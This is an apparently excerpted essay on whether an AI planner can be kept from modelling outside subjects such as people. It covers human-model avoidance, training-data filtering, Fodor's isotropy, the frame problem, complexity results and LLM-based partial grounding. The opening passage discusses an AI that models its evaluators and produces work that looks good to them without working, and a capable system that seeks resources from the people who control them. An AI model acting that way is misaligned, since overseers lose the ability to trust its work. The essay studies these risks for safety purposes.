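Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't model them. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and nothing about the experts, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it also has an accurate model of what experts approve of, it may have found a design that looks good to them but doesn't work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score is better evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject than if they practised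 on past papers. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep rejecting designs with visible flaws and adjusting the system will gradually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be much weaker than it would be with human models.

They also think programming mistakes would do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, the harm is likely to be worse when the objective refers to human preferences than when it refers to solving puzzles. And a system that predicts people well already has most of what it needs to manipulate them. It may also matter that an overseer can more easily tell whether a system thinks about people at all than whether it is thinking about them in order to manipulate them.

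The usual reply is that such a system would be much less useful. People want only a tiny fraction of what an AI could do, and picking out that fraction takes a great deal of information about what they want. A system with that information understands people fairly well, whether or not anyone intended this. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this. A transit system is for human passengers, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them.

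Leaving people out of what an AI models also makes it harder to supervise how the AI reasons. If people check only its answers, as they might with a physics problem, their feedback can contain little information about them. If they also judge how it reached those answers, it learns about their standards and ways of thinking. A developer who rules out human models therefore gives up some of the supervision that could catch bad reasoning early. The safety benefit may also disappear if the AI becomes much more capable. A very capable physics system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources.

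The objection about usefulness seems strong for most commercial work, including deliveries. The argument for leaving people out of the model is more convincing for jobs whose results can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, such as proving theorems. Even for those jobs, a developer would probably have to avoid training on ordinary text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an artificial environment is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human writing and video.

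### Withholding the training data

A less drastic method is to remove one subject from the training data. Recent experiments have tested this on subjects that developers may not want a model to know about, and on harmless substitutes for them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on documents containing stand-in knowledge about biological threats. A list of blocked terms flagged suspicious documents, and a trained classifier then reviewed them. The aim was a language model that durably lacked this knowledge but kept its general abilities.

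*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) withheld medical knowledge from language models while trying to preserve nearby subjects such as biology. The study removed individual tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, because models can learn a capability from brief passages in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering out whole documents to catch those passages discards a lot of useful text. This is a practical case of the basement problem, because medical facts are scattered through writing about other things.

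Researchers usually test how well the gap holds by training the finished model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it catches up. Filtering does fairly well on this test. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made the gap harder to close. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted it to become worse at predicting medical text. Their billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered to reach an unfiltered model's accuracy on medical papers. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted it to learn, though this trade-off improved with model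 size.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a reason to expect such gaps to become easier to close. They withheld individual skills from models of chess, Othello, molecules, bracket languages and web text. One chess model received no explicit training in how to respond to check, yet it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had. When later trained on the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would have needed, and that fraction shrank as the models progressed. A control rule of equal difficulty took much longer to learn, which suggests that the models learned the withheld skills quickly because they already knew so much related material. A 7-billion-parameter model regained a withheld programming language in the same way. Marosi and Antal conclude that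 filtering delays a capability but does not prevent it.

These results are compatible. Filtering can make a subject hard to recover today, and suppression can make it harder, while general progress steadily reduces the effort required. Marosi and Antal didn't test suppression, so it is unclear how far their conclusion extends to models trained like Glarou and Jaggi's.

All these recovery tests involve retraining, but a planner at work can also fill a gap by reading. Filtering the training text doesn't limit what the model later finds in a prompt or through a search tool, just as the softbot's starting knowledge didn't limit what `ls -a` could add. Whether the planner can use what it finds depends on its other skills. The chess result suggests that strong general skills may make up for much missing training, although reading a document is not the same as training on it. A designer who wants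 the gap to last would therefore have to control the planner's tools and inputs as well as its training data.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A delivery planner has no use for virology, so its developers lose little by removing it. Knowledge of how people respond to requests is harder to filter out because it is spread through almost everything people write, and a language model without it would struggle to understand the firm's instructions.

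## Isotropy and the lack of boundaries in general reasoning

A designer who keeps a subject out of a planner's vocabulary or training data assumes that the planner's job will never depend on that subject. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in general reasoning any fact may be relevant to any question, a property he called isotropy. If he was right, nobody can confine a general planner by listing the subjects it doesn't need. Isotropy doesn't imply, however, that the planner would actually consult those subjects.

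### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb set to go off soon. R1 infers that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this information but does not infer that the bomb will come out too.

The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1D1's deductions are correct, but there is no end to them, and nothing makes R1D1 consider the one about the bomb first.

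So the designers build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant. R2D1 saves no time because it has to examine an implication before it can label it. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who called this demand paradoxical because it seems we would have to examine everything to know what we may ignore.

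More knowledge would not have saved Dennett's robots. He supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. For this reason, Dennett denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what to believe on given evidence. An agent could believe what it should and still fail to recall the right belief when it needs it. According to Dennett, a planner has to be "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first going through it all.

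People seem to manage this. When Dennett makes himself a turkey sandwich at midnight, he relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, without considering either fact. Yet if someone told him the turkey was poisoned, he would change his plan at once.

This is the philosophers' version of the frame problem. Fodor called it Hamlet's problem, or when to stop thinking. In Dennett's thought experiment, the robot R1 stops thinking too early and its successors don't stop at all.

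According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a system given rules for what is relevant in each context must first recognise the context from its features, and that which features matter depends on a wider context. Suppose the delivery firm tells its planner to consider the dispatcher only on busy days. The planner then has to decide whether a street market makes a day busy. That depends on where the market is and what the parcels are, so the firm needs more rules to cover both.

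### Fridgeons and the choice of properties

The law of inertia seems to be a way to stop thinking, and AI researchers call relying on it "letting sleeping dogs lie." Fodor objects to this policy with the example of fridgeons, which all change whenever someone unplugs his fridge. The policy saves a robot work only if the robot's vocabulary leaves out such properties.

Patrick Hayes, who named the original frame problem with John McCarthy, objected that AI researchers were looking for a notation, and that anyone building a reasoner has plenty of practical reasons to prefer ordinary concepts. Seager answers that a person who has these reasons has already chosen the right categories and only needs to give them to the machine. A system meant to work in any domain would have to find those categories itself.

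Systems that learn their own categories may learn ones that differ from ours. Seager describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, some foxes, some bananas and an ambulance. After changes to the pictures that were almost too small for a person to see, it labelled them all as the same kind of mushroom. He suggests that whatever the classifier was sorting by overlapped with our categories but did not match them.

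This matters for anyone who wants to limit what a planner models. The delivery firm distinguishes roads from people and wants its planner to model only the roads. A learned planner might have a single category for afternoons when the northern stops finish early, which combines light traffic with a tired dispatcher. The firm's boundary between roads and people would then split that category.

### What vision leaves out

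Some parts of the mind avoid Hamlet's problem because they have so little information to choose from. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls them modules. A module makes inferences but can reach only a restricted store of information, and the mind's structure fixes this restriction fairly permanently. Fodor calls this restriction encapsulation. Reflexes are encapsulated too. You will blink if a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you trust that friend completely.

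Fodor's main evidence about perception is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but the one whose end fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over the line. It still looks longer after someone has measured both lines, even if they want the illusion to go away. Vision makes elaborate inferences from the light reaching the eye, but it can't use most of what the person knows. He thinks this makes sense for an animal, because one that saw what it expected or hoped to see would soon be dead.

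In a commentary printed with Fodor's précis, David Caplan suggests another reason why perception looks narrow. Most of what a person knows has no bearing on, say, the grammatical structure of a sentence they are hearing, so a system with access to all of it would behave almost as if it were encapsulated. Likewise, a delivery planner may ignore the dispatcher only because the dispatcher's information is no use to it. But in the illusion, outside knowledge would help and vision still doesn't use it, which is better evidence of a real barrier. Within its own small job, vision nearly meets the strict definition of confinement.

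Thinking and problem-solving, which Fodor calls central cognition, lack this barrier. He gives them two properties:

- **Isotropy.** Given suitable background beliefs, any piece of information can be relevant to any other. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives the example of tonight's football result and the beer in your friend's fridge. They seem unconnected until you recall that your friend's team was playing and that your friend drinks too much whenever it wins.
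- **Being Quinean**, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well supported a belief is depends on the whole system of beliefs to which it belongs.

Suppose the firm's second van fails to appear one Friday. It may have broken down, or the dispatcher may be ill. If nobody at the depot is answering the phone and the morning's parcels were in the wrong bays, illness is the simpler explanation because it accounts for all three facts. If we then learn that the phone line is down and a new employee sorted the parcels, a breakdown looks likelier again, although nothing about the van has changed. The simplicity of an explanation depends on other beliefs, so it can't be judged by examining the sentence "the dispatcher is ill" alone.

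### Fodor's argument against computational psychology

Fodor used these properties to argue that psychologists who treat the mind as a computer will never explain general reasoning. Put together from his précis and Chow's account of his later work, the argument runs as follows:

1. General reasoning works like scientific discovery and confirmation on a small scale.
2. Scientific confirmation is isotropic and Quinean.
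3. A computer responds only to local properties of its symbols, such as their form. Relevance and simplicity depend on context, which in the extreme case includes everything the system believes.
4. Checking everything the system believes would take far too long, yet people reason quickly and fairly well.
5. General reasoning is therefore not computation of this kind.

Fodor also thought the computational theory was the only plausible theory of mind, so he was pessimistic about explaining thought at all. He summed this up in a mock law of the nonexistence of cognitive science, which was that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

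Steven Pinker, in *So how does the mind work*, objects to Fodor's comparison of the mind with science because it credits individual minds with what a scientific community achieved over millennia. Common sense is far more modest, so there may be no gap between what people do and what computational models can do. Chow's own example supports this, since the motions of objects on Earth always bore on the motions of the planets, but nobody knew it until Newton. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality nobody could satisfy, and that we should replace it with an attainable one.

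These objections weaken the case for the Quinean property more than the case for isotropy. Individuals probably don't weigh each belief against all the others, and they usually settle for a good enough answer. But people can work out in seconds, without a scientific community, that a football result bears on the beer. Analogies also depend on connecting subjects that seemed unrelated.

### A mind made of modules

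Another reply is that the mind has no unencapsulated centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists use a looser idea of a module than Fodor's and think far more of the mind is modular. In *In defense of massive modularity*, Sperber (2001) calls his own version of this view extremist.

Its supporters then have to explain how a mind made of specialized modules can think so flexibly. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, suggests that sentences of natural language combine the results of different modules. He also proposes a mechanism, the supposer, that generates new sentences to consider. The mind then judges these sentences by the principles of explanation it uses to interpret what other people say. He thinks such a system could run without an impossible amount of computation.

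Carruthers's account may explain how isotropy is possible, but it doesn't remove isotropy. If a module that handles people and a module that handles routes can both contribute to one sentence, then facts about the dispatcher can bear on the order of stops. Carruthers also proposed a weaker sense of "encapsulated", in which most information simply goes unused on any one occasion. Chow cites a reply from the philosopher Richard Samuels, who pointed out that this only denies that people search through everything they know, which almost nobody thinks they do. The difference matters for confinement because Fodor's kind of encapsulation makes the outside fact unavailable, whereas in the weaker sense the fact is available but happens not to be used.

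### Settling for what is cheap and useful

Samuels and Carruthers also argue that a computer would not have to check everything, because it can use quick search methods that look at a small part of its knowledge and usually find something helpful. Fodor replied that choosing the right method for a situation already requires a judgment of relevance, which starts a regress. Chow finds this unconvincing because a few surface cues might trigger a method automatically, though with occasional mistakes.

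He is more sympathetic to another worry. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but somebody had to think of putting those two words together. When AI programs succeed with such methods, Chow argues, it is because their programmers had already worked out what was relevant. (John Vervaeke and Johannes Jaeger have since argued that judging relevance isn't computation at all.)

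Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, developed mainly to explain how listeners work out what a speaker means, gives one account of how people might choose. On this theory, information is more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions they can draw from it and the less effort it takes to process. The football result is highly relevant to a guest who wants a beer, because one easy inference settles whether to bring some. The size of the crowd might also have some remote bearing on the beer, but working it out would take more effort than the answer is worth. Listeners try the easiest interpretation first and stop once they reach one that is as relevant as they had reason to expect, and this stopping rule is the theory's solution to Hamlet's problem.

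This is close to the formula from Ho and colleagues, which scores a mental picture by its usefulness minus the effort it requires. The difficulty is that nobody knows how useful a thought will be before having it. Sperber and Wilson answer that evolution has shaped perception and memory to bring up promising material without any calculation. That is plausible for people, whose ancestors long needed to notice the right things. An AI planner would have to learn in training what is promising, and what it noticed would depend on what had been useful there.

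### Do people solve the problem?

Chow answers that they don't, at least in the form that troubled Fodor. He separates keeping the amount of thinking manageable, which quick methods can do, from considering the right things. People almost never know everything that bears on a question, and he sees no sign that human thought tries to make sure nothing relevant is missing. Scientists and philosophers do try, which is partly why their progress is slow.

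People can fail disastrously to notice what is relevant. Seager retells the story of a man cleaning out a petrol tanker, who filled it with water to drive out the flammable vapour. When he came back to check the level, it was too dark to see, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He missed a very short inference, even though the procedure he was following exists because of the vapour. Dennett also thinks that people plan rather sloppily, and that they make up for it by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go.

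Chow thinks that people's quick methods for finding relevant knowledge work because that knowledge is already in a helpful order, though he admits that nobody understands how the mind arranges it. He compares it to a large bookcase in which someone is looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. A quick look near the start of the alphabet will find Conan Doyle if the books are ordered by author, but if they are in random order, no search method will do well except by luck. De Sousa proposed that emotions help narrow the search, since fear, for instance, turns attention to a danger before any reasoning starts.

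### What isotropy means for confinement

If a planner reasons isotropically, nobody can rule out a subject in advance by its content. A belief about a particular friend connects the football to the beer, and a delivery planner could easily pick up similar beliefs. It might learn that the dispatcher supports a local team and is generous with the second van after a win. Football results would then be relevant to the order of the northern stops. Nobody listing forbidden subjects for a delivery planner would think of football, and adding it would achieve little because the dispatcher's mood shows in other ways.

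Fodor's claim is about which facts can support which beliefs. It applies to planning only indirectly, because a planner has to form beliefs about which actions would work. Dennett quotes a puzzle from McCarthy that illustrates this. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, this person answers that it doesn't exclude one either. After a bridge is ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, and McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce.

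He is a dunce only because he has misunderstood what kind of task a puzzle is. At a real river with a bridge, his plan would be the best one. The bridge is relevant to getting across in both cases, but a shared understanding that only the boat counts excludes it from the puzzle. To stay confined, a general planner would need to treat its real job as a puzzle, and nothing in isotropic reasoning would make it do so.

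Isotropy means that any fact may bear on a question, but it leaves open how often a reasoner will notice. R1 overlooked a bomb that it knew was on the wagon, and a planner with no barriers might route vans for years without thinking about the dispatcher's football team. This kind of narrowness is easier to overcome than that of vision. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal however long someone stares at them, whereas a hint, a little more time or a more efficient way of searching could be enough to lead the planner to consider the team.

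Chow's bookcase also suggests which outside things are likely to come up first. If a planner most easily finds whatever its knowledge places near the task, remote connections like the football will seldom matter. Dispatchers are more likely to come up, because people who write about deliveries also write about dispatchers, and a language model trained on their text probably stores the two close together.

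## The computational cost of finding what is relevant

Even a planner that quickly finds promising facts has to decide which of them belong in its task model. Judging 40 candidates separately would take only 40 judgments, but it would miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose roadworks have closed the main road, and the diversion passes under a bridge that is too low for the delivery van. A planner that represents the closure but not the van's height sends the van along the diversion, and it gets stuck at the bridge. If the planner represents the height but not the closure, it sends the van to the roadworks, where the driver follows the signs to the same bridge. The planner can avoid this outcome only by representing both facts.

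To be certain of finding the best set of factors, a planner might therefore have to compare every possible set. Each factor is either in or out, so $n$ factors give $2^n$ sets, and 40 factors give about a trillion:

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

A computer that checked a million sets per second would need almost 13 days to check every possible set of factors drawn from 40, and about 36,500 years for 60. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more factors in the same time.

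A large number of possibilities doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Forty names can be ordered in about $8 \times 10^{47}$ ways, yet a computer alphabetises them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try them all. Complexity theory studies which problems have shortcuts like this. Roughly, a problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and intractable otherwise.

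### Three hardness results

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that propositional planning is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide whether any plan reaches a goal, given a list of yes-or-no facts, a starting state and a set of STRIPS-style actions. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Planning is hard partly because a short problem can have an extremely long solution. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes a few lines to describe and over 18 quintillion moves to solve.

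Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which uncertain facts directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. Inference means calculating the probability of one fact given others, such as the probability that the second van comes early given that it is Friday and traffic is light. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

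Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin studied how to choose which facts to observe before making a decision, given a network and a limited budget. Of the three problems, this is the closest to a relevance judgment. They proved that it is hard even in networks without loops, where ordinary inference is easy. Its class, $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, contains NP and probably much harder problems. A planner has to search through sets of possible observations, and evaluating a single set can mean adding up a huge number of possible results.

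Nobody has proved that NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problems are intractable, but most computer scientists believe they are.

All three problems become easier when facts interact in limited ways. If the facts form a chain in which each directly influences only the next, Krause and Guestrin's method finds the best observations efficiently. Finding a plan is also easy if no action requires a fact to be false or makes a true fact false. The computation required therefore depends heavily on how the facts are connected, as well as on how many there are. A general planner can't assume that the connections form a chain, because a football result can affect a van's route.

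### What worst-case results leave open

These proofs concern the worst case. No method solves every case of an intractable problem quickly, but a method may still do so for most of the cases that come up. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, point out that programs often solve large instances of NP-complete problems in reasonable time, especially with clever shortcuts.

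Fodor worries that a person has too many beliefs to search. Shanahan and Baars also argue that this worry is not really about intractability, which depends on how fast the work grows as beliefs are added. A program can find one record among a billion sorted records in about 30 comparisons, because each comparison halves the number left. Shanahan and Baars consider a harder case, in which the relevant belief is a conclusion the person has never drawn and nothing on the surface of their other beliefs points to it. They reply that people miss many such conclusions, so a theory of human thought doesn't have to explain how anyone would find them all.

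In *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, Schneider points out that a chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it needs shortcuts for choosing which moves to examine. She considers this the same relevance problem that Fodor described. Since a chess program is plainly a computer program, the problem can't show that human thought is something other than computation. Her example also shows that planning can take a lot of computation even in a narrow domain. A chess program plans only about the board, but it still has to ignore most of what could happen there.

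The hardness results make it very unlikely that any planner could reliably weigh every combination of factors in a large world, but they don't prevent a planner from adding one well-chosen outside factor to a small model. Going from 12 factors to 13 raises the number of combinations from 4,096 to 8,192, which is still trivial for a computer. To support the expectation that planners stay narrow, someone would have to show that even selective widening usually isn't worth the extra computation.

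### Whether heuristics solve the problem

*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that psychologists cannot explain how people compute an intractable function by appealing to heuristics, which are quick methods that often work but come with no guarantee. Appealing to heuristics is the usual response to intractability, for programs as well as people.

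Suppose that, according to a theory, drivers always consider the best possible set of factors, and finding this set is intractable. A psychologist adds that drivers find it with a heuristic. If the heuristic always found the best set quickly, the problem would be tractable. If it doesn't, drivers aren't doing what the theory describes. Van Rooij and her co-authors therefore recommend revising the theory's account of what people compute. Under the revised theory, for instance, drivers might find the best set only when few factors interact.

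One reply is that people only act as if they perform the calculation, so its difficulty doesn't matter. Wright and van Rooij, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examine five readings of "as if" and conclude that none avoids the problem.

Another reply is that people have a toolbox of simple methods that suit their surroundings. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) accepts that such methods can be very accurate while using little information, but argues that they are a less secure basis for a theory of rationality than they appear. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues consider the toolbox along with two other proposals, that people make the best use of limited mental resources and that the mind consists largely of modules. They argue that all three only move the intractability from thinking to evolution, which had to produce the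 right methods or modules.

The argument by van Rooij and her colleagues is convincing against a theory that claims people find the best answer. It matters less to an engineer, who can be satisfied with a program that often finds a good one. But AI raises a question similar to the one about evolution, because training has to find the planner's shortcuts. That search also takes computation, and the shortcuts may work only in conditions like those of training.

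Speed alone is also easy to achieve. Chow describes a thinker who considers only the first three items on a grocery list, whatever the task, which is very fast and almost always useless. He makes a similar objection to "satisficing", or stopping at the first answer that is good enough. A rule for when to stop doesn't explain how the system sets its standard or recognises an answer that meets it.

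### Processes that compete for attention

Shanahan and Baars propose dividing the search for relevant information among many parallel processes. They consider the design of Dennett's third robot absurd because the robot examined implications one by one and so ran into Hamlet's problem. They draw instead on global workspace theory, which Baars developed to explain consciousness. In this theory, specialist processes in the brain compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the other processes, which may respond with information of their own, and the competition starts again.

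They illustrate this with an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A system that tested one possibility at a time would check whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a global workspace, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds as soon as one appears.

Brain imaging gives the theory some support. In one experiment, words activated only visual word areas when people were unaware of seeing them, but much more of the brain when people were aware of them. This is evidence that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but not that it broadcasts the right information.

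The computational argument is stronger for finding analogies, which Fodor considered the extreme example of isotropic reasoning. The program MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen") first uses a quick test to compare the current problem with every case in its memory, then examines the best candidates carefully. With enough parallel processors, the time depends on the size of the cases, not their number. The number of steps that an earlier program, ARCS, needed on an ordinary computer could grow with the square of the number of cases.

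Parallel processing doesn't remove the problem of combinations. A system could easily run one process for each of 40 factors, but running one for each of their trillion combinations would take more processes than the brain has neurons (about 100 billion).

Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. This may be circular, because it seems to assume the ability they set out to explain. A process that looks for elephants in an inkblot can rate its relevance by how closely the blot resembles an elephant, but a football result doesn't resemble the beer in a friend's fridge. The process that stores the result would have to identify it as relevant to someone thinking about beer. Rivers (2018), in *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?*, argues that the theory fails because it doesn't supply the standards a system would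 need to recognise relevance. Schneider is more optimistic and treats the global workspace as the beginning of a solution.

The objection shows that competition between processes doesn't fully explain relevance, because it leaves open how the system gets the ratings. The system might learn them from the results of including or omitting things.

### How planning programs reduce the work

Planning programs use several methods to avoid examining everything, one of which is to work backward from the goal. The program marks every action that could produce a fact in the goal, then every fact those actions require, then every action that could produce those facts, and so on until it finds nothing new to mark. In a simple STRIPS problem, it can safely discard whatever is unmarked. If the goal is to deliver parcels, the program discards the action of tuning the van's radio because no chain of actions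 leads from it to a delivered parcel.

This method would keep the traffic message to the dispatcher if the model included the message's effect on the second van. The program would work backward from the delivered parcels to the second van and then to the message, and it would mark the message as relevant whether or not the firm wanted the planner to send such messages.

A second method is to ignore delete effects, the facts that an action makes false. In this simplified problem, a van that drives from the depot to Elm Street is then in both places. Facts only accumulate, so a plan is easy to find, and its length gives a rough estimate of how far away the real goal is. The planner uses such estimates to choose which possibilities to explore first. A bad estimate slows the search but doesn't produce an invalid plan, because the final plan still has to obey the full rules. The estimates tend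 to be poor when resources can run out. For instance, the van never runs out of fuel in the simplified problem, so the estimate leaves out every refuelling stop.

A third method limits how many specific actions the planner creates. Most planners begin by grounding the problem, which means filling the slots in each general action with every suitable combination of objects. Consider moving a parcel from one van to another at some location. With 200 parcels, 20 vans and 50 locations, this one general action becomes

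$$200 \times 20 \times 19 \times 50 = 3{,}800{,}000$$

specific actions. Halving the number of each kind of object leaves 225,000, about a seventeenth as many. In partial grounding, the planner creates only the actions it expects to need. This can save a great deal of work, but the planner will find no plan if every possible plan needs an action it left out.

### Learning which objects matter

Researchers increasingly train models to predict which actions or objects a plan will need. PLOI, a method by Silver and colleagues (2021), scores the importance of each object using a graph neural network, which processes objects and the relations between them. The method learns to score objects by removing them from training problems and testing whether the planner can still find a plan. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because nobody has to define relevance beforehand. But the accuracy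 of the scores on a new problem depends on how closely it resembles the training problems.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, gave this job to a language model. GPT-5 read a description of each planning problem and removed the objects, actions and types of fact it judged unnecessary. A standard planner then tried to solve what remained. They tested this on 25 problems in each of seven domains. The table shows averages for three domains, counting only problems that every method compared there could solve.

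| Domain | Version | Grounded actions | Solving time (seconds) | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | full | 72,000 | 704.7 | 94.9 |
| | reduced | 46,000 | 396.2 | 82.5 |
| Buying goods from markets | full | 385,000 | 695.7 | 623.9 |
| | reduced | 17,000 | 27.8 | 850.0 |
| Flying passengers | full | 243,000 | 1,154.2 | 457.0 |
| | reduced | 48,000 | 371.3 | 493.2 |

In one of the flying problems, GPT-5 removed three people whom the goal didn't mention and cut the number of aircraft from 24 to 11. It also removed a faster way of flying that uses more fuel and reduced the possible fuel levels from seven to two. The planner could still get everyone to their destinations, but such cuts can lead to more refuelling.

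The results for stacking blocks show that a smaller model can also lead to better plans when planning time is limited. The planner kept improving its solution until time ran out, and with fewer actions to consider, it completed more rounds of improvement.

The planner found valid plans for 139 of the 175 reduced problems, compared with 161 of the originals. The 139 included 10 problems that it couldn't solve in their original form. GPT-5's judgment was much better in some domains than in others. Every reduced problem about stacking blocks could still lead to a valid plan, but only 8 of the 25 in a farming domain called Agricola could.

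### Recovering from an omission

If a planner's model leaves out an object that every plan requires, the planner finds no plan. If it leaves out a condition that an action depends on, the planner may find a plan that doesn't work, because the action looks possible when it isn't. Canonaco and colleagues used a separate program to check each plan against the original problem. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, since the checker only has to follow the steps.

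A checker can't detect anything that the original model also leaves out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the robot and the cup, the robot doesn't consider that the cup might contain a spoon, because its goal doesn't directly involve one. If nothing in its model connects the spoon to the cup, the robot will discover the mistake only when it looks for the spoon in the cupboard.

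PLOI first gives the planner only the objects with high scores. If the planner fails, PLOI lowers the required score and lets it try again with a larger set, which can eventually include every object. Leaving out a needed object therefore usually makes planning slower instead of making it fail. Canonaco and colleagues' method can also retry, by sending GPT-5 a description of the error, but they allowed only one attempt in their tests. Their results therefore show how often GPT-5's first judgment was good enough.

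A timeout may not reveal whether a planner lacks an object it needs or has too much to consider. Adding objects helps in the first case but makes the second worse. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses timeouts by breaking the problem into smaller parts. A language model either suggests the next action from general knowledge or uses knowledge of the specific domain to predict an intermediate state for the planner to reach. Predicting states worked better, which suggests that general knowledge alone is a weak guide to what a particular problem needs.

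Recovery that starts only after a failure also omits some useful objects. In Canonaco and colleagues' tests, PLOI led to valid plans for 90 of 100 problems, but its plans for flying passengers had an average cost of 7,389.6, compared with 457.0 for the full problem. Costs varied so much that a few very bad plans may account for most of the difference. Still, a procedure that stops adding objects once it has a working plan cannot detect that another aircraft would have greatly reduced the plan's cost.

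The same would be true of a delivery planner that began with one van and a road map. On a normal day it would find a route that met every promised time and would not need to add the dispatcher. On a very busy day there might be no such route, and the planner would start adding whatever it had learned was likely to help. The second van and the dispatcher would probably be among the first additions, because they had helped with late parcels before. The firm could prevent this by restricting which objects the planner may add, but then on some days the planner would report that it has no plan. If the firm wanted the best possible route rather than an acceptable one, the planner would have a reason to consider the dispatcher on normal days too.

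## The value of information as a rule for what to model

A planner that looks for the best route, instead of stopping at an acceptable one, needs a way to tell whether another fact is worth considering. Decision theory's rule is to consider the fact if the expected improvement in the plan outweighs the time and computation needed to consider it.

### A bridge that may be closed

The value of information is the expected gain from knowing something before acting. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, developed the theory in the 1960s to calculate how much reducing an uncertainty is worth.

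Suppose the delivery planner has to choose between two routes. Route A always takes 60 minutes. Route B crosses a bridge and takes 40 minutes if the bridge is open to traffic, which has a probability of 0.9. If the bridge is closed, the van has to turn back and the trip takes 100 minutes. A planner that can't find out beforehand should choose Route B, which takes an average of

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 100 = 46 \text{ minutes.}$$

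A planner that finds out first can take Route B when the bridge is open and Route A when it is closed. Its average is

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 60 = 42 \text{ minutes.}$$

Knowing about the bridge therefore saves 4 minutes on average, and the bridge belongs in the task model if checking it costs less than that. In general, the value of knowing a fact $x$ is

$$\text{VOI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

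where $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ turns out. In the first term, the planner picks the best action for each possible value of $x$. In the second, it has to pick one action for all of them.

The value depends heavily on how much doubt there is about the choice:

| Probability that the bridge is open | Average without knowing (minutes) | Average with knowing (minutes) | Value of knowing (minutes) |
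|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40.6 (Route B) | 40.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 46 (Route B) | 42 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 58 (Route B) | 46 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 60 (Route A) | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 60 (Route A) | 58 | 2 |

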